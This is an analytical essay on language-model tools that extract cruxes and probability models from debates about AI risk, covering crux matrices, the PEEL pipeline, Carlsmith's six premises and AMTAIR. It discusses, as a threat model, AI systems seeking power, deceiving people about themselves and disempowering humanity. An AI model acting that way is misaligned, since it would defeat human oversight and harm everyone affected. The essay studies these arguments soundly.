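The test set was a collection of what the author calls AI manifestos. The writers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk; Katja Grace of AI Impacts; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield counted as one speaker for their joint paper on cooperation in AI development, and a team from DeepMind counted as another.

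The author shows matrices from three runs. The first used seven essays, with 10,000 characters from each in blocks of 4,000. The second used 16,000 characters per essay, and the third used ten essays, with 12,000 characters from each in blocks of 3,000. The number of cruxes varied between runs because it depends on how many subtopics the model finds. Six slightly different runs of the pipeline produced the 64 example cruxes in the post, an average of about eleven per run.

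Some of the results are sensible. One of the highest-scoring pairs appears to combine the claim that superintelligent AI poses control problems too hard for current methods with the claim that AI's potential benefits outweigh its existential risks. The author summarises the dispute as whether the risks can be addressed and, if they can't, whether the benefits justify accepting them. Anyone who follows the debate will recognise this dispute, but they could have named it without the tool. The cruxes are also very broad. Whether AI will have mainly positive effects on society is almost the whole debate, and CFAR's advice for a crux that vague would be to look for a crux of the crux.

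Several cruxes repeat each other. The author points out two adjacent rows in one table that express essentially the same disagreement. The model writes one crux per subtopic without access to the others, so two subtopics about danger can easily produce the same statement. Other subtopics have too few speakers, with only two, one or none. The author lists merging and filtering cruxes among the next steps.

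The comparisons between speakers are more revealing, because a reader who knows the writers can check them. The model found disagreements between Altman and Amodei, which the author thought were perhaps the most interesting to follow up, and between the DeepMind team and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield. It also found disagreement between Yudkowsky and Grace, which surprised the author because they are usually on the same side. In the run the author examined, it found no disagreement between Andreessen and Buterin, although Buterin is much more cautious.

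The post does not explain why the disagreement is missing. The passages that the tool sampled may not have included Buterin's warnings, or the model may have marked either Buterin or Andreessen as unknown. The method may also hide differences of this kind. Suppose four writers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10%, 40% and 95%. A statement that splits them most evenly puts the first two on one side and the last two on the other, so it can't show the gap between 1% and 10%, or the much larger gap between 40% and 95%. Andreessen and Buterin are both enthusiastic about technology, so a line between enthusiasts and pessimists would leave them together.

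The author used the logs to trace one error. For one crux, the model had put Grace among those who disagreed, citing her supposed claim that working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment. That claim came from a sentence in her essay, which says that avoiding capabilities research is bad because such research is "so helpful for learning". But Grace was listing other people's opinions in order to respond to them, and the model recorded this one as hers.

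This may account for some of the surprising disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky. On the homepage of the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, the developers say that grounding every claim in verified quotes minimises hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Here the quote really was in Grace's essay, so checking that it existed would not have caught the mistake. The link to the source did let a person find the mistake, but only after someone who knew Grace's views noticed that the result looked odd.

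Later steps can't repair such an error, because the model writes each crux from the extracted claims and the speakers' names, without the essays. Cutting essays into blocks may make the error more likely, since the sentence that introduces a list of other people's views could fall in one block and the list in the next. The author calls essays that describe other people's views a "tough but necessary case" for the tool. They are common in the AI risk debate, where a careful essay may spend several pages on the other side's best arguments.

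### Working the controversy matrix by hand

A pair of cruxes can get the highest possible score in the matrix even when all the speakers hold the same opinions on both cruxes, although high scores are supposed to mark the pairs on which opinions diverge most. Suppose four speakers all accept "AI will transform the economy" and all reject "Governments should leave AI companies alone". Each speaker accepts one statement and rejects the other, so each adds 1 to the pair's score, which reaches the maximum of 4.

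In another example, two speakers accept both "People will lose control of advanced AI" and "Governments should pause AI development", and two reject both. The speakers split evenly on each statement, but the pair gets the lowest possible score because each speaker takes the same stance on both statements and so scores 0.

Rewording one statement reverses both results. If the model had written "Governments should let AI development continue", no speaker's opinions would be different. But the two worried speakers would accept the first statement and reject the second, the other two would do the opposite, and the total would rise from 0 to 4.

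| Stances of the four speakers | Pairs of speakers who disagree on at least one crux | Matrix score | Score after negating the second crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept the first and reject the second | 0 of 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Two accept both, two reject both | 4 of 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Two accept the first, two reject it; all unknown on the second | 4 of 6 | 2 | 2 |

This happens for any number of speakers. Let *d* be the number who take different stances on the two cruxes, *s* the number who take the same stance, and *u* the number with at least one unknown stance. The score is

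*T* = *d* + 0.5*u*.

Negating one crux swaps *d* and *s* and leaves *u* unchanged. With *n* speakers, the new score is *s* + 0.5*u*, which equals *n* − *T*. So the top-ranked pair would go to the bottom if the model had happened to phrase one of its cruxes the other way round.

The pair about control and benefits probably scores high because of how its statements are phrased. One is pessimistic and the other optimistic, so a pessimist such as Yudkowsky would presumably accept the first and reject the second, while Andreessen would do the reverse. Both speakers would score 1. If the model had instead written that the existential risks outweigh the benefits, both speakers would score 0, and the same disagreement would rank as the least controversial in the set.

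Unknown opinions also distort the ranking. In the last row of the table, nobody has said anything about the second crux, but the pair scores higher than the one with two opposed camps. The effect grows with the number of speakers whose views are unknown. In the run with ten essays, if only two writers have known views on both cruxes, the other eight contribute 4 points in total, whatever the two think, so the score must fall between 4 and 6 out of 10.

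The matrix could still help readers spot groups of linked beliefs, because a score near either end of the scale can show that people's views on two questions go together. Readers would first have to remove the cruxes on which all the speakers agree, and then count high and low scores equally.

One of the author's simpler tables works better for finding disagreement. It lists how many speakers accept each crux and how many reject it, so negating a statement only swaps the two counts, and a claim that everybody accepts can't be mistaken for a controversial one. All this applies to an early prototype, and the Institute may score cruxes differently in later versions.

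### A split without a conclusion

Better scoring would fix the ranking, but the statements would still come from a prompt written only to find a split between speakers, which is just the first of the two tests for a crux. The author's description also mentions statements that determine which side of a debate a speaker takes, but nothing in the prompt covers this. The prompt doesn't specify a debate or a conclusion, and it has no instruction to check whether any speaker would think differently about anything if the statement turned out to be false.

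Vera and Tomas, for example, are split one against one on whether people could control powerful AI, and also on whether today's techniques are enough to build it. Nothing in the prompt favors the claim about control, even though it is the only one of the two that is a crux for them.

Looking for an even split can also miss real cruxes. Suppose nine of ten speakers are worried about AI, and the tenth is relaxed only because they believe people will always be able to switch an AI off. Without that belief, the tenth speaker would be as worried as the others, so it is a crux between them and each of the other nine. But it divides the group nine to one, and a model prompted to favour even splits would pass over it for a claim that divides the worried speakers five to four.

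An organisation that runs a survey could add the missing test with fairly little extra work. It could send the finished statements back to respondents and ask whether they agree with each one, and how their overall view would change if it proved true or false. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants much the same second question, using conditional forecasts. Checking with respondents would also correct mistakes like the one about Grace, because they would state their own positions. With published essays, the writers usually aren't available to ask, so a tool would have to work out from the text which claims each writer's conclusion depends on.

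## Reconstructing experts' chains of reasoning from transcripts

When a speaker isn't available to answer questions, a tool has to infer from their words what their conclusion depends on. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) attempts this with the Lex Fridman podcast. The interviews usually last two or three hours, and the guests include many of the best-known people in AI. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a September 2026 revision reworked the method and applied it to 493 episodes. Its main finding is that optimists and pessimists about human extinction disagree mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and much less about values.

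If that is right, it is fairly good news, because new evidence can, at least in principle, settle a question about cause and effect. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) gave people short descriptions of disputes and found that participants expected disputes over values to be harder to resolve than disputes over cause and effect.

### Five types of premise and three links

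Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as a reasoning chain, which consists of a conclusion, its premises, and the way the premises combine to support it. They sort premises into five types.

| Type | Form | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | X is or was the case | Formal verification never reaches complete certainty (Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | X will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
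| Causal | X leads to Y | Automation produces wealth gaps (the investor Ray Dalio) |
| Definitional | X counts as Y | Claims that nobody can test are religious speculation, not science (Andreessen) |
| Evaluative | X is good or bad | Moving people into better, more creative jobs is desirable (Altman) |

A factual premise or a forecast is an assertion that the speaker doesn't justify within the chain. The other types connect two things, such as a cause and an effect. Koçak and colleagues illustrate the difference between causal and evaluative disagreement with a company considering opening a daycare centre. Its employees might disagree about whether the centre would make life easier for parents, or about whether it is fair to help only parents.

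Three operators link the premises:

- **Implication (→)** means that accepting one premise gives sufficient grounds for accepting another, though the step need not be strictly logical.
- **Combination (+)** joins premises that count together. Depending on the context, the conclusion may need all of them, or any one may be enough.
- **Evaluation (^)** attaches a value judgement to a premise.

In the December version, for instance, part of Yampolskiy's chain of reasoning is that safe AI must do what humans want and humans have no universal ethics, so nobody can align AI with all of humanity.

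The double meaning of "+" matters for finding cruxes, because refuting one of two premises undermines a conclusion that needs both, but not one that either premise could support on its own.

### From an interview to a list of conflicts

Truong and colleagues call their pipeline PEEL, for "Premise Extraction using Ensemble of LLMs" (large language models). It turns interviews into comparisons in four steps:

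1. Summarise the interview. A model cuts the transcript into passages on a single topic, and the models summarise what the guest says in each.
2. Extract the chains. From the summaries, the models list the guest's conclusions with the premises and links behind them. They also add any implicit premises that the argument seems to need, and mark them as such.
3. Sort the conclusions. The models give each conclusion between one and three topics, and label it optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on each.
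4. Compare opposing chains. The models take an optimistic and a pessimistic chain on the same topic and look for the premises on which they conflict.

In most of these tasks, two "worker" models do the same job without access to each other's answers. A third model, the integrator, compares their answers and produces the final one, which may differ from both. In December the workers were DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the integrator was GPT-4.1. Models from different companies should make fewer of the same mistakes, but they may well share some because they have learned from much of the same text.

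The revision yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. The attitude labels apply to topics, not people. For example, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI being too capable. The models labelled this optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

The 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk make 9,222 pairs. Truong and colleagues left out 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, and the models compared the remaining 9,182 in three stages.

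They first checked whether the two conclusions in each pair conflict. If one speaker could hold both, the pair is not a disagreement, however different the two people sound. By this test, 7,526 pairs (82%) conflict.

The models searched those pairs for divergences, meaning specific premises that conflict. They found 19,499 divergences in 7,477 pairs, about 2.6 per pair. In the other 49 pairs, the conclusions seemed incompatible but no particular premises did.

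Finally, they separated root divergences from derivative ones by asking whether settling one disagreement would dissolve another. A divergence that would dissolve is derivative. A root divergence would remain even if the speakers settled their other disagreements, and a pair of speakers can have several.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy, the two extremes on the list of P(doom) estimates, make a good test case. They spoke to Fridman in separate episodes. In the revision, LeCun's chain has 15 premises and leads to the conclusion that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy's has eight and leads to the conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. The models found seven points where the two chains diverge.

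| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI will keep improving, eventually modify itself, and interact with malicious people | Forecast | Yes |
| If some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones against them | Existential risks allow no second chance | Causal | Yes |
| Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough | Existential risks allow no second chance | Factual | Yes |
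| Gradual progress lets engineers add guardrails at each stage | Permanent safety would need bug-free software for a century or more, which nobody has ever achieved | Causal | No |
| Designers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | Formal verification never reaches complete certainty | Factual | No |
| Better AI will be more controllable | An AI that modifies itself can keep code elsewhere, so no guarantee will hold | Causal | No |
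| Jet engines became safe through decades of refinement | Permanent control is like perpetual motion | Causal | No |

According to the models, all four derivative disagreements follow from the one about gradual progress. Truong and colleagues conclude that the dispute comes down to "three specific, researchable questions". This is more useful than two percentages, and readers who know both men will recognise their arguments.

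But some of the labels are doubtful. In two of the roots, a claim of LeCun's conflicts with the same premise of Yampolskiy's, that there is no second chance. If LeCun accepted that premise, both disagreements would presumably disappear, so they look more like one root than two. The models also labelled one causal and the other factual, which affects the statistics on types of disagreement.

The root about gradual progress is weaker still, because the two forecasts are compatible. AI could advance gradually and still end up modifying itself. Even if the two men agreed that progress will be gradual, Yampolskiy could still argue that formal verification never reaches certainty, a claim the models classify as derivative.

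Even the two conclusions may be compatible. An aircraft engineer can believe both that nobody can guarantee a jet engine will never fail and that the risk of flying is manageable. LeCun and Yampolskiy may disagree about how much safety is enough, but this is not one of the seven divergences.

The December version mapped the same two interviews differently. LeCun's chain had 12 premises and Yampolskiy's had 31. The method then allowed only one root, which was factual: LeCun thinks that designers can control AI's behaviour, while Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The revised roots are more useful, since the old one comes close to restating the two conclusions. Still, the two versions would give readers different ideas of what underlies the dispute.

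### The pattern across thousands of pairs

Speakers use some types of premise more than others, so a raw count of roots would be misleading. Truong and colleagues instead compare the roots with a base rate, how often each type would be a root if the models had picked premises at random from the two chains. LeCun and Yampolskiy have 23 premises between them: 12 factual, seven causal, three forecasts and one definitional. Random picks would be factual 52% of the time, causal 30% and forecasts 13%. The actual roots are one factual premise, one causal premise and one forecast, so forecasts are overrepresented and factual premises underrepresented.

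The table gives the averages for existential risk and for two other debates, with base rates in brackets.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
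| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts together make up about two thirds of the roots but less than 40% of the premises. Causal claims are 11.5 percentage points more common among roots than among premises (95% interval 6.4 to 16.9), and forecasts are 15.0 points more common (11.1 to 19.0). Each conclusion appears in dozens of the 7,477 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent, and Truong and colleagues therefore resample conclusions instead of pairs. Guests with several conclusions still count several times, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

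The excess of causal claims and forecasts seems real, but part of it may come from the method of comparison. The guests were not replying to each other, and a premise can only clash with something the other person said. Five of LeCun's premises are about bioweapons and AI persuasion, which Yampolskiy's chain doesn't mention, so they can't produce a divergence even if Yampolskiy rejects all five. Specific facts will often go unanswered in this way, while a broad claim about where AI is heading will nearly always have an opposing claim in the other chain. Each pair was also chosen to include an optimist and a pessimist, and people with opposite attitudes to extinction tend to make opposite forecasts.

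The evidence that values are seldom the source of the dispute is weaker, because it depends on how the models classified disagreements as roots or derivatives. Evaluative disagreements make up 16.0% of all divergences about existential risk, close to their base rate of 16.6%, so the speakers clash over values about as often as their premises would lead one to expect. The share is well below the base rate only among the roots, at 11.1%, because the models often classified evaluative disagreements as derivative. The excess of causal claims and forecasts does not depend on this classification, since it appears among all the divergences.

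Truong and colleagues also had the models group the chains by the causal story they tell. They then arranged the stories by hand under five questions about existential risk:

- How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge?
- Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it?
- Does the danger come from human misuse or from AI acting on its own?
- Will AI protect humanity or succeed it?
- Is precaution premature or overdue?

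This list is probably more useful to a newcomer than the percentages. It also shows how often the two sides talk past each other. For example, their most common arguments could both be true. The most common pessimistic argument, from 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. The most common optimistic one, from 10 speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

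### Jobs and companionship

Optimists and pessimists conflict much less often about jobs. Only 869 of 2,358 pairs (37%) fail the test of whether one speaker could hold both conclusions. For example, someone can believe that AI will make most people richer but hurt truck drivers.

Altman and Dalio, for example, both expect automation to eliminate jobs, but they have four root divergences. Two are causal disagreements about whether everyone will share in the gains and whether the labour market will correct itself without new policies. The other two are evaluative disagreements about whether the transition is desirable and whether harm to many people calls for an emergency response when the average person benefits.

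The economist Paul Krugman and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee have a simpler disagreement, which comes down to whether AI is already displacing workers on a large scale and whether it will. Truong and colleagues call the debate about jobs the most resolvable of the three, because researchers can check the first question against data and much of the second will become clear with time. Their method needs care with the word "already", because the interviews go back to 2018. A guest who spoke before ChatGPT and one who spoke after it may disagree about the present because they were describing different years.

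The debate about companionship (AI friends, romantic partners and social robots) has the lowest rate of conflict, at 26% (265 of 1,030 pairs), and by far the largest share of evaluative roots. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that AI can make people less lonely, and says that 80% of conversations with the app make users feel better. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcaster, worries about AI personas on dating apps because he values real human contact. Truong and colleagues note that in his chain of reasoning, Huberman questions whether contact with an AI is worth as much as the contact it replaces, but doesn't dispute Kuyda's measurements.

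They say disagreement over values distinguishes this debate from the other two. The contrast is fair, but the evidence comes from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions. Evaluative roots exceed their base rate by 4.0 points, with an interval from −8.8 to 17.2, so values may be no more common among the roots than among the premises. Causal roots are more frequent here too and exceed their base rate by 18 points.

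### What people checked

Two doctoral students checked the extracted chains against 30 of the summaries. In November 2025 they found 11 of 109 chains only partly satisfactory. In June 2026, after changes to the method, they had no reservations about 196 of 200 chains, and neither found any invented content. One student thought three conclusions were too brief or vague and another was missing.

This is a very good result for the step it covers, but the students compared the chains with summaries written by models, not with what the guests had said. If a summary left out a guest's "probably", or attributed to the guest a view the guest was only describing, a chain that repeated the error would still pass. Most of the older episodes have no official transcripts, so the transcripts came from an automatic service with a reported accuracy of 98%. The June check also reused the 30 summaries from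 November. A fresh sample would have been a harder test, particularly because Truong and colleagues tuned their prompts to this podcast.

Deciding what counts as a separate conclusion is also partly a matter of taste. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks AI will increase inequality. One student had listed this view as a conclusion, while the models had made it a premise of Ng's argument that debates about alignment are a distraction. The student accepted this as a reasonable difference, but the difference still affects the results because PEEL compares people only when their conclusions share a topic.

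For the later stages, Truong and colleagues report how often the models agreed. On existential risk, all three models agreed in 86.4% of cases about whether a pair conflicts. The two workers found the same conflict for 74.2% of the divergences and traced it to exactly the same premises for 59.9%. Both workers matched the final label of root or derivative in 72.5% of cases, but the integrator had their answers when it chose that label, so the match is not independent confirmation.

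People did much less at these stages. The authors resolved 31 divergences that the integrator had assigned a type outside the five, and they arranged the causal stories under questions. The main results depend on whether pairs really conflict, whether the divergences are genuine, and which ones are roots, but the authors report no test in which people judged any of these. An easy first step would be to ask a few readers to label a hundred pairs without seeing the models' answers.

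Some smaller findings changed between versions. In the December version, optimistic conclusions had about one fewer premise than neutral ones, and a smaller share of their premises were causal. Definitional disagreements were also overrepresented among the roots. In the revision, optimists and pessimists use much the same mix of premises, and definitional disagreements are no longer overrepresented. The broad finding about causal claims and forecasts appears in both versions, which is some evidence for it.

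Another design would involve people from the start. In *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts*, Anastasiou and De Liddo (2024) propose that a model draft an argument map and keep the original words and their timestamps beside each claim, so that a person can confirm, edit or reject it. They gave three models the transcript of a European Parliament session with European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde and got three clearly different maps. One was mainly about inflation and another mainly about the success of the euro. They had not yet tested whether human editing improves the maps, and editing maps of 493 long interviews would be slow, but an editor could at least catch mistakes that a summary hides.

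### Premises that nobody stated

In the revision, 76% of the conclusions rest on at least one implicit premise, compared with 96% of the chains in December. The models add these premises to fill gaps in the argument. This method assumes that the speaker is trying to be coherent and must therefore believe something that fills each gap. That assumption is often reasonable. For example, when Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to software that stays free of bugs for a century, he obviously thinks that nobody has ever made such software.

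Often, though, several premises could fill the gap. Koçak and colleagues note that people may not be able to say accurately what drove their preferences, so a model working from a summary can hardly be certain which premise a speaker relied on. In the comparison of Kuyda and Huberman, every divergence involves at least one implicit premise. One divergence is between the claim that AI can make users feel deeply seen and the claim that replacing human contact in dating is undesirable. According to PEEL's own labels, neither speaker stated either claim, though both may be fair guesses.

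Values are the hardest case, because people rarely say that extinction would be bad. A method based on transcripts might therefore miss disagreements about values that speakers never state. Adding implicit premises partly addresses this, and in December more than 90% of the evaluative premises were implicit. Truong and colleagues also point out that PEEL does detect a dispute over values when one appears, as with Altman and Dalio. They cite the adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters as further support.

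The example of Altman and Dalio is weaker than it seems, because both of its evaluative roots depend on premises that the models supplied for Dalio. PEEL therefore found the dispute partly in its own additions. For Yampolskiy, the December version added five evaluative premises, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad. The revision includes no evaluative premises for either him or LeCun. Truong and colleagues write that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, which is surely true, but that claim can't come from the chains.

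The disagreement most likely to go unnoticed is about how much risk is worth taking. Two people may agree that extinction would be terrible and that its probability is 1%, but disagree about whether new medicines and greater wealth justify that risk. Yampolskiy's demand for a guarantee and LeCun's confidence in gradual improvement could reflect such a difference. PEEL would find it only if the models happened to include it in both chains.

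Some disagreements about evidence don't fit the five types either. Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory, while Yudkowsky describes step by step how an AI might escape. The models label the two roots of this dispute factual and causal, but Truong and colleagues read it as partly about what counts as evidence. They acknowledge that they have no separate type for such disputes. When they corrected unusual labels by hand, they counted disagreements about evidence as evaluative, so the evaluative category includes some disputes that have little to do with morality.

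A root divergence is also not necessarily a crux. PEEL tests whether settling one disagreement would dissolve the others, but not whether it would change anyone's conclusion. If LeCun accepted that existential risks allow no second chance, he might become much more worried, or he might reply that gradual progress will give people plenty of warning before the stakes are that high. His response would depend on how much his conclusion depends on each of his 15 premises, which the chain doesn't record. The December version scored each premise from 0 to 100, but the score was the models' confidence that the premise was present in the argument, not the speaker's confidence that it was true.

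## Turning arguments about AI risk into probability models

Unlike PEEL's chains, a probability model records how much a conclusion depends on each premise. Each claim in the model has a probability, and a formula combines these into an overall estimate. If two people fill in the same model, both tests for a crux can be done by arithmetic, by comparing their probabilities and calculating how much each difference changes the estimate. The formula for Vera and Tomas was a small model of this kind. Published arguments are harder to convert, because someone has to choose the claims and writers seldom give a probability for each one.

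### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is unusually easy to convert, because he wrote it as a list of premises with probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that all six of these come true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy and persuasion), makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would mean to gain power over people.
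2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
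6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

From the second premise on, each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth, for example, is the chance of disempowerment in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The probability of the whole argument is therefore a product:

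P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

Carlsmith assigned his last three premises probabilities of 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 25%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so his probabilities for the first three premises must have multiplied to about 20%. By May 2022 he had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review the argument and estimate its premises, as Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They put the overall probability at 1%. Readers can easily recalculate Carlsmith's 5% by substituting the superforecasters' figure for any one of the last three premises and keeping his other estimates.

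| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with their figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed AI seeks power and does great damage | 65% | 25% | 1.9% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.1% |

Of the three, the fifth premise is the biggest crux, because one side's estimate (40%) is eight times the other's (5%). The gap in percentage points is larger on the fourth premise, at 40 points compared with 35, but only ratios matter when the probabilities in a chain are multiplied. A debate between the two sides might sensibly start with whether people could still stop AI systems that had already done serious harm.

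The superforecasters' numbers are slightly inconsistent. Their last three values multiply to 0.5%, and the first three premises can only lower that, yet they gave 1% overall. This is probably because each figure summarises a group's answers to one question, so no single forecaster necessarily held all of them. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline may partly explain why this is higher, but people can also give different answers when they break the same risk into different pieces.

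A known weakness of long chains of premises is that small doubts at each step compound. Six premises at 80% each give a total of 26%, but at 70% each they give 12%, less than half as much. Some reviewers thought that Carlsmith's format pushed people towards low estimates for this reason. In the thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he acknowledged the question but replied that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things it requires. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

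### From a chain to a network

A chain suits an argument in which each step depends on all the ones before it. Often, though, one factor affects several others, or an outcome has several causes. A Bayesian network can represent this. Each claim is a node, and arrows run to it from its parents, the nodes that directly influence it. A table gives the node's probability for every combination of its parents' states. The probability of any complete set of answers is then

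P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ).

One network based on Carlsmith's argument has a node for whether developers deploy a potentially misaligned system. Its parent nodes are the strength of the incentives and whether the AI deceives people about itself.

| Chance of deployment | AI deceives people | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 90% | 75% |
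| Weak incentives | 60% | 30% |

Suppose there is an 80% chance of strong incentives and, independently, a 50% chance of deception. The chance of deployment is then the average of the four entries, weighted by the probability of each combination: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 75%. A node with two parents needs four entries, one with three needs eight, and one with ten would need more than a thousand.

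Leaving out arrows is also a claim, since a network treats unconnected events as independent. If a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail and each fails 10% of the time, a network with no connection between them gives a risk of 1%. But if both fail whenever a developer is careless, and never otherwise, the risk is 10%. Modellers usually fix this by adding the shared cause as a node, but they have to think of it first. Arrows also can't form a loop, so a network can't directly show an arms race in which each side's fear increases the other's.

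### MTAIR and its automated successor

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) built such networks by hand. David Manheim and colleagues read influential arguments, broke them into claims, and took probabilities from interviews and the literature. Like Cottier and Shah's diagram, their map led from hypotheses through debated propositions to research agendas and catastrophe scenarios, but it also had numbers. They used Analytica, a commercial modelling program that could vary a number and show whether the conclusion changed much. MTAIR included Carlsmith's argument as an "inside view" of how a catastrophe might happen, then weighed its result against "outside views" such as how often new technologies have transformed the world.

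This history comes mostly from *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Valentin Meyer's master's thesis. The chapter estimates, from team reports and the models' complexity, that each model took 200 to 400 expert-hours. Each model represented only one worldview, meaning one person's complete set of values for the nodes, and updating it required rebuilding much of it. The chapter also describes a faster approach by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts to write short trees of conditional forecasts themselves. The resulting questions had nine times the information value of those on ordinary forecasting platforms.

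Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, gives the manual work to a language model. His system, AMTAIR, converts a paper into a network in four steps:

1. Extract the structure. The model finds the causal claims in the text and writes each as a node, with causes indented beneath their effects. Carlsmith's report yielded 23 nodes and 29 arrows.
2. List the missing numbers. A program writes a question for every probability that the network needs. Carlsmith's network needed more than 100.
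3. Estimate the probabilities. The model uses the author's figures where there are any and otherwise infers them, often from words such as "likely".
4. Fill the gaps by rule. Where a probability is still missing, the program assumes maximum entropy, the greatest possible uncertainty. For a yes-or-no claim with no other information, that means 50%.

A person can check the structure before the model adds any numbers, which is useful because getting the structure right took several attempts. One early prompt led the model to invent nodes, apparently to make the argument complete, and to confuse causes with logical support. The later prompt instructs it to "reveal the causal structure already present in the author's thinking".

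The prompt for the third step is much looser. It tells the model that it is an expert in probabilistic reasoning and should estimate the probabilities. The version printed in *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on the system's design, has places for the questions and the extracted structure but not for the source text. Unless Meyer supplied the paper separately, the model had to rely on the node descriptions and whatever it had learned about Carlsmith in training. Either way, the network mixes the author's beliefs with the model's guesses, and the file format has no label to tell them apart.

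The rule of assigning 50% to questions a writer doesn't address causes a related problem. A probability of 50% is a strong claim about many of these questions, although Meyer calls the rule conservative. If the superforecasters had said nothing about the fifth premise, the rule would have replaced their 5% with 50% and multiplied their total by ten. The rule can also hide a crux, because if two writers disagree on a question that neither discusses, both of their networks get 50% for it.

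### What Meyer measured and what he expected

The thesis includes two worked examples with enough numbers to check, and both contain errors. The first is a standard exercise about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Rain has a 20% probability, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% when it doesn't, so it runs 32.2% of the time overall. AMTAIR's output gives 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for wet grass, but the figure for wet grass should be about 45%. The two figures seem to have been swapped, although Meyer cites this example as evidence that the probabilities are coherent.

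The Carlsmith network has a larger error. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 20.8%, with a 95% chance of existential catastrophe if that happens and none if it doesn't. Those values imply a catastrophe risk of 19.8%, about four times the 5% that the top node correctly shows as Carlsmith's estimate. The 20.8% is close to what his first three premises imply together, so the model may have attached it to the wrong node. A program could catch both errors by checking each overall probability against the conditional ones. Meyer leaves detecting such inconsistencies to a future version.

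He reports that two people with experience in formal logic mapped the same text independently. They agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal links and 70% of the nodes, but their probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.6 and differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Such differences are understandable when a paper says only that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare. Vague wording also limits how well any program can extract probabilities, because there may be no single right number.

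An appendix gives AMTAIR's own F1 scores for structure as about 0.75 to 0.80 on well-organised texts. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found, and 1 is perfect. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. The system's probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates 70% of the time. This margin is generous for small risks, since a network that turned Carlsmith's 5% into 19.8% would fall within it. The appendix doesn't give the number of texts, nodes or runs behind these figures, so they are best treated as rough impressions. The speed advantage is harder to doubt, since the two people took four to six hours each and AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes.

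Much of the rest describes expected results. In the design chapter, Meyer leaves comprehensive validation to future work and describes what assessments "would likely reveal". The chapter's figure of 70% to 80% structural accuracy is the level at which Meyer thinks the system would be useful. The "Red-Teaming Results" section of the *Discussion* chapter describes attacks that should be tried. That chapter also lists identifying cruxes among the benefits that "theoretical analysis suggests".

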